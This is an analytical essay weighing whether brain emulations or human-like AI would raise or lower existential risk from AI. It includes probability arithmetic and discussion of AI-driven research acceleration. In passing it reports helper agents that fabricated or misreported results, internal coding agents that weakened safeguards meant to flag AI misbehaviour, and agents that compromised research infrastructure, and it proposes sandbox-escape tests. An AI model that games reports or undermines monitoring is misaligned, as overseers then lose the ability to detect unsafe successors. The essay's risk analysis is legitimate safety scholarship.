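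METR measured how fast one company's models improved, mostly on tasks with clear answers. For this to lead to catastrophe, the acceleration would have to continue well beyond the range anyone has observed and produce an AI that people cannot control, and people would have to build and run it anyway. A faster pace makes it more likely that safety work falls behind, but it doesn't show that any of these conditions will be met.

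Genewein and colleagues are unsure even about the first of them. They describe three ways AI can help make better AI. It can write better code and designs. It can produce data, tools and proofs for later models to learn from or look up. Groups of agents can also divide up the work, specialise, and use the resources they save to support more agents. They think weak versions of these feedback loops are already running, since companies use AI to design chips and tune training. But they think the process might still stall fairly quickly, because even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments.

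They list seven things that could slow progress beyond human-level AI. Their list is about AI in general, so the last column below adds what each would probably mean if emulated people were doing the research.

| Possible bottleneck | How it would slow progress | With emulated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material to train on | Much the same, since they would also have to train the new AI |
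| Money and materials | Investment, chips or energy cannot grow fast enough | Worse, since emulations need a lot of chips themselves |
| Limits of neural networks | The present approach never reaches human level | Less serious, since they could look for another approach |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | The same |
| Borrowed concepts | Models trained on human ideas cannot form new ones from raw data | No obstacle to the researchers, though perhaps one for the AI they build |
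| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score a system that is better than people | Less serious at first, since fast human judges could check more |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead governments to limit AI | Depends on whether the limits apply to emulations |

Most of these obstacles concern the AI being built, not its builder, so emulated researchers would face them too. The main exceptions are the limits of neural networks and the reliance on borrowed concepts. Agents that can refine an approach but not replace it would stall if the present approach stopped producing progress. Emulated scientists would be no worse at inventing a new approach than living scientists, who have done so several times. Human-level AI that cannot form new ideas is therefore less likely than emulations to start a lasting acceleration, although Genewein and colleagues think that large groups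 of such AIs might still go far beyond what one could do.

### Whether a successor is as safe as its builder

An AI that is safe to use can still help make an unsafe successor, because the two are separate systems. The AI may write the new model's training data, grade its answers or fix its code, but this work doesn't transfer the AI's dispositions the way copying an emulation would. The work could also pass on the AI's faults.

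AI already helps with the stages of training where developers shape how a model behaves. In July 2026, as Kirgis and colleagues note, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model called Luna and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model behaviors such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. OpenAI did not mention Sol's contribution in its 81-page safety document for the models, so outsiders would have had little evidence about whether it made Luna more or less safe.

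Researchers could compare a successor with its builder by putting both in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment they are supposed to stay inside) and counting how often each uses passwords or files from outside it.

Even a large difference in safety between one model and the next would not show what effect AI help had, because the company may also have changed the training data, the size of the model or the safety methods. To isolate that effect, a company would have to develop the same model twice, once with agents doing some of the work and once with people doing it instead, and then give both versions the same tests. This would be extremely expensive for a leading model. It could be done with small models, though they might not have the same faults.

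There is some evidence of how agents behave while doing research, and it is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more impressive. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to check their work, caught the problem each time. The evidence from OpenAI is more worrying. EconoTimes reports that, according to an incident report OpenAI published in October, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company can catch an unsafe successor only if its tests and monitoring systems work, and if agents maintain those systems, one bad change could affect every later model.

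A company also has to be willing to stop. OpenAI partly did so in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it put further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced family of models, because of possible hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59 per cent. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the company's overall use of computing power did not fall very much.

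The same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The people in charge see the danger and continue, and emulations of them might do the same. Companies use AI agents for this work despite the agents' own reasons for not building successors, which Salib thought could delay self-improvement.

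### Whether alignment research speeds up as much

If AI sped up alignment research at least as much as it sped up everything else, faster development might not be so worrying. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but it wrote in its September report that it "cannot assume" progress in safety will keep pace.

OpenAI has at least put more effort into safety. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment there, counted in working weeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The count measures how much effort researchers put into safety, but not how much they discovered or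 whether agents helped them more than they helped colleagues who were making models more capable.

One result about alignment research is encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which several agents worked in parallel on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI cleverer than they are. The agents did better than human experts in a limited comparison. They could measure the strong model's performance after each attempt, so they always knew whether an idea had worked.

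The agent failed at the personas project, which was also fairly close to alignment research because it was about controlling how language models behave. It did produce one finding that interested the human authors. Training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. A small result like this could be useful to a safety researcher who recognised its value. The agent was much worse at deciding which questions were worth asking.

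This suggests that AI will help most with the parts of alignment that can be scored. Capability research has many such scores, including benchmarks, training speed and the cost of running a model. Some alignment research has them too, but it is much harder to score whether a system would behave well in a situation its developers have never thought of, or whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as unsolved for systems that are better than people. They add that it could hold back self-improvement, since an AI that can't tell whether a change made its successor generally smarter can't reliably improve it. A developer could probably still make a system considerably more capable with imperfect scores, but relying on them is more dangerous when the aim is to make the system safe.

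Salamon expected emulations to favour alignment because they would speed up thinking more than computing. Present AI may have the opposite effect, since it does best at running and scoring large numbers of experiments. It would favour alignment only if researchers found good ways to score more of the alignment problem, or if agents became much better at judging their own work. That judgement is unreliable for now. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents reviewed their own drafts more generously than human experts did. If an agent judged the safety of a new model as generously, developers might not discover the model's safety problems until people were using it.

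## How much risk emulations and human-like AI would add

If an AI company's agents help to build an unsafe model, they add to the risk only if the company would otherwise have built something safer, or nothing. The same is true of emulations. Premise 5, that emulations and human-like AI leave the world in more danger, therefore depends on what people would build without them.

Simple probability calculations show what has to be true for premise 5 to hold and which disagreements matter, but they can't show how large the risk is, because the inputs are guesses. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people who work on existential risk, estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. The figures below are therefore illustrations.

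### One dangerous transition or two

Three probabilities are enough to begin with:

- a is the chance that de novo AI built by people, without emulations, causes an existential catastrophe.
- e is the chance that emulations themselves cause one.
- b is the chance that de novo AI built after emulations causes one, given that the world has survived the emulations.

The term e covers everything that could go wrong with emulations apart from de novo AI. For example, competition might turn them into something inhuman, or a government might use them to stay in power permanently. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that digital people who never age could keep one set of values in force for a very long time. It also gives a reason to hope that e is small, which is that researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as roundworms before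 people, so everyone else should get some warning.

Without emulations, the risk is simply a. With emulations first, the world has to survive them and then survive the later AI. The chance of surviving both is (1 − e) × (1 − b), so

total risk = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − b) = e + b − eb

(Subtracting eb avoids counting the same catastrophe twice.) Emulations lower the risk if this total is less than a, which means that (1 − e)(1 − b) has to be greater than 1 − a. Rearranging gives

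b < (a − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose that a is 0.30 and e is 0.05. Emulations then reduce the total risk only if b is below 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. If b is 0.20, the total is 0.24, and emulations have made the world safer. If b is 0.28, the total is about 0.32. The later AI is then slightly safer than the one people would have built without emulations, but not by enough to offset the danger of the emulations themselves.

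If e is zero, the condition becomes b < a, and the order of arrival matters only if b differs from a. Nesov worried that emulations would speed up dangerous and safe research alike and leave the odds unchanged. In that case b equals a, and having emulations first can only do harm, because it adds e without improving the odds.

The next table gives the highest b at which emulations still break even.

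| | e = 0.02 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | none |
| a = 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| a = 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

If e is 5 per cent, someone who puts a at 10 per cent should want emulations first only if they would roughly halve the risk from de novo AI. Someone who puts a at 60 per cent needs them to reduce that risk by only about two percentage points. The more pessimistic people are about their own ability to handle AI, the more danger they should accept from emulations. Benson-Tilsen is one such pessimist. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he warns that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but thinks this risk would probably be well worth taking, given the threat from AGI. He objects to the research that would come before uploading.

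The calculation changes if AGI exists before the first emulation, as djbinder expects. In 2011, Salamon and Shulman mentioned a possible sequence like this, in which a partly controlled AGI helps people make emulations, who then make a more sophisticated AGI. Emulations can't affect the risk from the first AGI, so that risk is the same in both worlds and drops out of the comparison. Suppose the original 0.30 consists of a 0.10 risk from the first AGI and, if the world survives that, a risk of about 0.22 from its more powerful successors. Only the 0.22 is left for emulations to reduce, but e is still 0.05, so b now has to be below 0.18. Emulations that arrive later therefore have to remove a larger share of the remaining risk to make up for the risk they add.

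### Whether people would build it anyway

So far the arithmetic assumes that somebody builds powerful de novo AI in either world. Let q be the chance that this happens without emulations, and p the chance that it happens in a world that has survived them. Then

risk without emulations = q × a

risk with emulations = e + (1 − e) × p × b

Suppose that emulations are harmless in themselves (e = 0) and that powerful AI is less risky if it is built after them (b = 0.20) than if people build it alone (a = 0.30). Suppose also that people alone would have a 50% chance of building it (q = 0.5), while emulations would be certain to build it (p = 1). The total risk is then 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 without emulations and 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 with them. Emulations raise the total risk by a third, even though the AI built after them is safer, because they double the chance that it is built.

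This is the strongest case for premise 5, and it depends on q being low. With the other numbers unchanged, emulations raise the risk only if q is below two thirds. At present q looks much higher, because several rich companies are trying to build such AI and already use AI to speed up the work. Also, q covers the whole future, and even a 5 per cent chance of success each year would give people a 92 per cent chance of succeeding within fifty years. For q to be low, human researchers would have to be unable to build powerful AI, or they would have to stop trying permanently.

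However, today's value of q may be the wrong one to use. AGI may be only a few years away and human emulations are probably decades away, so if emulations come first, the most likely reason is that governments have halted AI development. In that world q is lower, and the effect of emulations depends largely on whether they strengthen or weaken the halt.

Suppose the halt reduces q to 0.3, which makes the risk without emulations 0.09. If emulations can do AI research where inspectors can't see it, and p rises to 0.6, the risk with b at 0.20 is 0.12 even if e is zero. If they instead work as treaty inspectors, as Shulman imagined, and p falls to 0.2, the risk drops to 0.04. But setting e back to 0.05 raises it to almost 0.09, which removes nearly all of the benefit. When a halt is working well, even a small danger from the emulations themselves is hard to justify.

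### The cost of arriving early

Emulations might also bring dangerous AI forward, leaving people less time to prepare. Suppose that without emulations, people would build it in twenty years with a risk of 0.30, and that each calendar year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point. If emulations bring the date forward by eight years, people's preparations will have lowered the risk only to 0.38. The emulations' own work would then have to lower it by another twelve points to reach the break-even value of 0.26.

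Whether emulations could make up for the lost years depends on what kind of preparation matters. Fast emulations could do decades of theoretical work in the remaining twelve years. They could do much less to speed up a treaty or the founding of a trusted regulator, since these depend on living people changing their minds and on politicians who may need decades to gain enough influence. An early date may therefore do little harm if safety depends mainly on a better theory, but the lost years are hard to replace if it depends mainly on institutions.

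A catastrophe that comes sooner isn't necessarily more likely, as Nesov pointed out to Dai in 2012. If people left to themselves were certain to build an AI that killed everyone, then risking an earlier disaster for some chance of avoiding it altogether would reduce the long-run risk. If the gamble failed, the people alive at the time would lose some years of life. That loss matters, but the formulas above leave it out.

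Waiting also has risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these add up to 0.1 per cent a year, eight years of waiting adds about 0.8 per cent, far less than the eight points from preparation in the example. Bostrom also thinks the danger of staying in the present situation is low compared with that of the step to AI. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei disagrees, citing the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, and none shows any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. Amodei thinks it is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that killed its makers and then colonised the universe would be as easy to see as they would have been. Other dangers,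 including unknown ones, would then deserve more weight, and so would the risk of waiting.

One reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without going on to colonise anything. The difficult step might also be in the past, since nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin. The Great Filter is therefore a weak reason to hurry, though it is a fair warning against assuming that delay has no downside.

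### Schools, computers and other scientists

Schools, cheaper computers, and immigration rules that let computer scientists move to where the jobs are also help people build AI. If emulations are an existential risk because they could build dangerous AI, then secondary education seems to be one too. Philosophers say that an argument like this "proves too much", because the same reasoning would also establish something hardly anybody believes.

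The usual reply is that emulations differ in scale and speed. A school system adds researchers over decades, and the same schools educate the regulators, safety researchers and voters who have to deal with the results. Within weeks, Shulman's hypothetical million fast copies would add far more research labour than the world has ever had, too quickly for most institutions to respond.

That is a good reply for cheap, fast emulations, but not for the first expensive ones. The fifty emulations in djbinder's example would do only as much research as 250 people, and a few universities could train 250 more AI researchers for a tiny fraction of the cost. Nobody would call those graduates an existential risk, and it is hard to see why the emulations' research would make them one. If the emulations were copies of the best people in the field, they might do more than 250 average graduates, but one could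 also get more research done by hiring the best people.

Some writers accept the conclusion the objection treats as absurd, at least for computers. Bostrom thinks faster hardware progress is probably bad on balance, setting aside its benefits to people alive now, partly because it brings machine intelligence sooner. He recognises that earlier computers did a lot of good. They made the internet possible, for example, and with it much of the work on AI risk. But he suspects that people now have enough hardware for such purposes.

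Amodei distrusts this last step. People in the nineteenth century might well have thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s that they had enough computing power, but both would have been wrong. She warns that accepting every such judgement "would lead to madness", and people have no obvious way to tell which ones are right. Her point also applies to emulation research, because nobody can now list everything that might come of a complete map of a brain, just as nobody in 1960 could have listed the uses of the internet.

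Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* applies the same worry to the sciences behind emulation. It presents a case for delaying research into uploading (another word for emulation) until people better understand whether it is a good idea. But the fields involved have many other uses. Neuroscience helps medicine, and imaging technology helps monitor pollution and find landmines. The article concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term, although there may eventually be research that people should restrict.

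Benson-Tilsen goes furthest, and applies his argument to AI safety research too. Researchers who tried to make AGI safe had to study how AGI might work, and he says those who did so in public sped up AI without finding out how to align it. So he isn't singling out emulation. But someone who thinks publishing safety research has been good has a reason to doubt his standard, because it seems to rule out most attempts to align AGI.

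The objection defeats the simplest form of the worry, that emulations are dangerous because they could help to build dangerous AI. Far too many other things could help with that too. But the objection doesn't defeat premise 5, which compares the size of the effects. More schools probably change p and b slowly and in both directions, whereas a sudden, enormous research workforce controlled by one company could change them a lot before anyone else reacted.

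### When the alternative is another AI

The alternative to human-like AI that isn't an emulation is usually a different AI. A company that decides against training a model with human-like values will normally train another model to do the research rather than employ only people. In that case, the choice has little effect on whether, or roughly when, somebody builds a more powerful successor.

This removes the main reason to think that emulations might raise the total risk. An emulation would otherwise add a transition that the world could have skipped, but here the world goes through two transitions anyway, one to some AI and another to the more powerful AI it builds. Human-like values make the first AI less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, and may also make it less likely to sabotage its successor or pass on faults without mentioning them.

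| Who does the research | Risk from the builder | Risk from the successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less human-like AI | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| A human-like AI | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| A human-like AI that greatly speeds up a race | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the human-like AI lowers the total risk because it is less dangerous than the AI it replaces, even though the successor is no safer. It would raise the total only if the risk from the successor rose above about 0.29. That could happen, as in the third row, if resembling a human scientist made the human-like AI a much better researcher. Present agents are poor at recognising when an approach has failed. This is one of the few things that still slow the research down, and a model with a good scientist's judgement as well as values might remove it.

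People might also trust a human-like AI too much. If a company gave it more access and checked its work less because it seemed decent, a small flaw in its values could do more damage than a large one in an AI that people watched closely.

A company can also keep its model out of this kind of work. Anthropic, for example, deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A human-like AI without such limits clearly adds risk compared with the same AI under them, at least if the company's rivals don't take up the work instead. So whether human-like AI adds risk depends on the alternative. Using it is probably safer than having another AI do the same job, but probably more dangerous than leaving the job undone.

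### Whether to speed up emulation

Most early writers on the subject wanted emulations to come before AGI but were unsure about funding research on them. Salamon reported that in an informal poll at a workshop during Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Byrnes says in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that people worried about AI, himself included, have traditionally regarded getting emulations before AGI as desirable but unrealistic.

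A smaller group looked at the question more formally at a two-day workshop after the Singularity Summit in 2011. Its report gave a roughly 14 per cent chance of a "win", meaning a good outcome for humanity, if de novo AI came first. If everything short of a win counts as a catastrophe, then a is 0.86. Emulations would then be worth having first even if e were 0.15, as long as b was below about 0.84. Yet the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation.

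Timing was the deciding factor. The group thought that such research would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that an earlier date probably made a win less likely. Dai asked whether the same reasoning also counted against accelerating de novo AI. He was told that it did, and that the Singularity Institute already recommended against it. The estimates are weak evidence. The report said that the method for collecting them had many shortcomings, and Dai, who was much more pessimistic, wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes as wins.

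The advice can make sense even though the group was so pessimistic about de novo AI. Funding emulation research only slightly raises the chance that emulations come first, and it may make AI arrive earlier in every other case. Suppose that the total risk is 0.24 if emulations come first and 0.30 otherwise, and that a research programme raises the chance of emulations coming first by five percentage points. The programme then lowers the risk by 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3 percentage points. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, the programme does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by four months.

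For a pessimist the limit is less strict. If the totals were 0.70 and 0.86, the same programme would reduce the risk by 0.8 percentage points, and would be worth having unless it meant losing nearly ten months. But a shift of five percentage points is a lot to expect from any programme when AGI may be so close. In their talk, Salamon and Shulman were most doubtful about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

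Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation fit this arithmetic fairly well. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks that promoting it is more attractive to people who

- are pessimistic about whether humans can solve the problem of controlling AI;
- are less worried about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, and a world with several competing powers;
- expect emulation and de novo AI to arrive at about the same time;
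- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

Someone pessimistic about control would give a a high value. The worries in the next item raise e or b, or suggest that leaks from the research would bring dangerous AI sooner. Timing matters because extra money can change which technology comes first only if the two would arrive at about the same time. If one is thirty years ahead, speeding up the other by a few years won't change the order. The last condition also makes sense, since emulation can't lead to superintelligence very soon, and once emulations exist, they would probably not wait until very late to build it.

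Many people in 2026 would meet the first condition, but the third looks hard to meet, since AGI seems likely to arrive long before human emulations. A long halt in AI development would narrow that gap, so djbinder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, concludes that nearly all the value of emulation research lies in that scenario. djbinder also doubts that emulations would lower b by much. They are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI, and developers could probably learn about human values more cheaply from living people and language models.

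80,000 Hours is not sure that accelerating emulation would be good overall. It warns that the world might have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI, and somebody could still build those afterwards. But it says the work could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulations substantially more likely to arrive first. This is close to Bostrom's view but isn't independent support for it, since 80,000 Hours adapted its list of considerations from his book.

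80,000 Hours is more confident about studying how to govern emulations. That work would help lower e without bringing dangerous AI closer, so it avoids the trade-off that troubled participants at the 2011 workshop. 80,000 Hours would also like someone to work out whether people should be promoting emulation at all, and knew of nobody working on that question full time.
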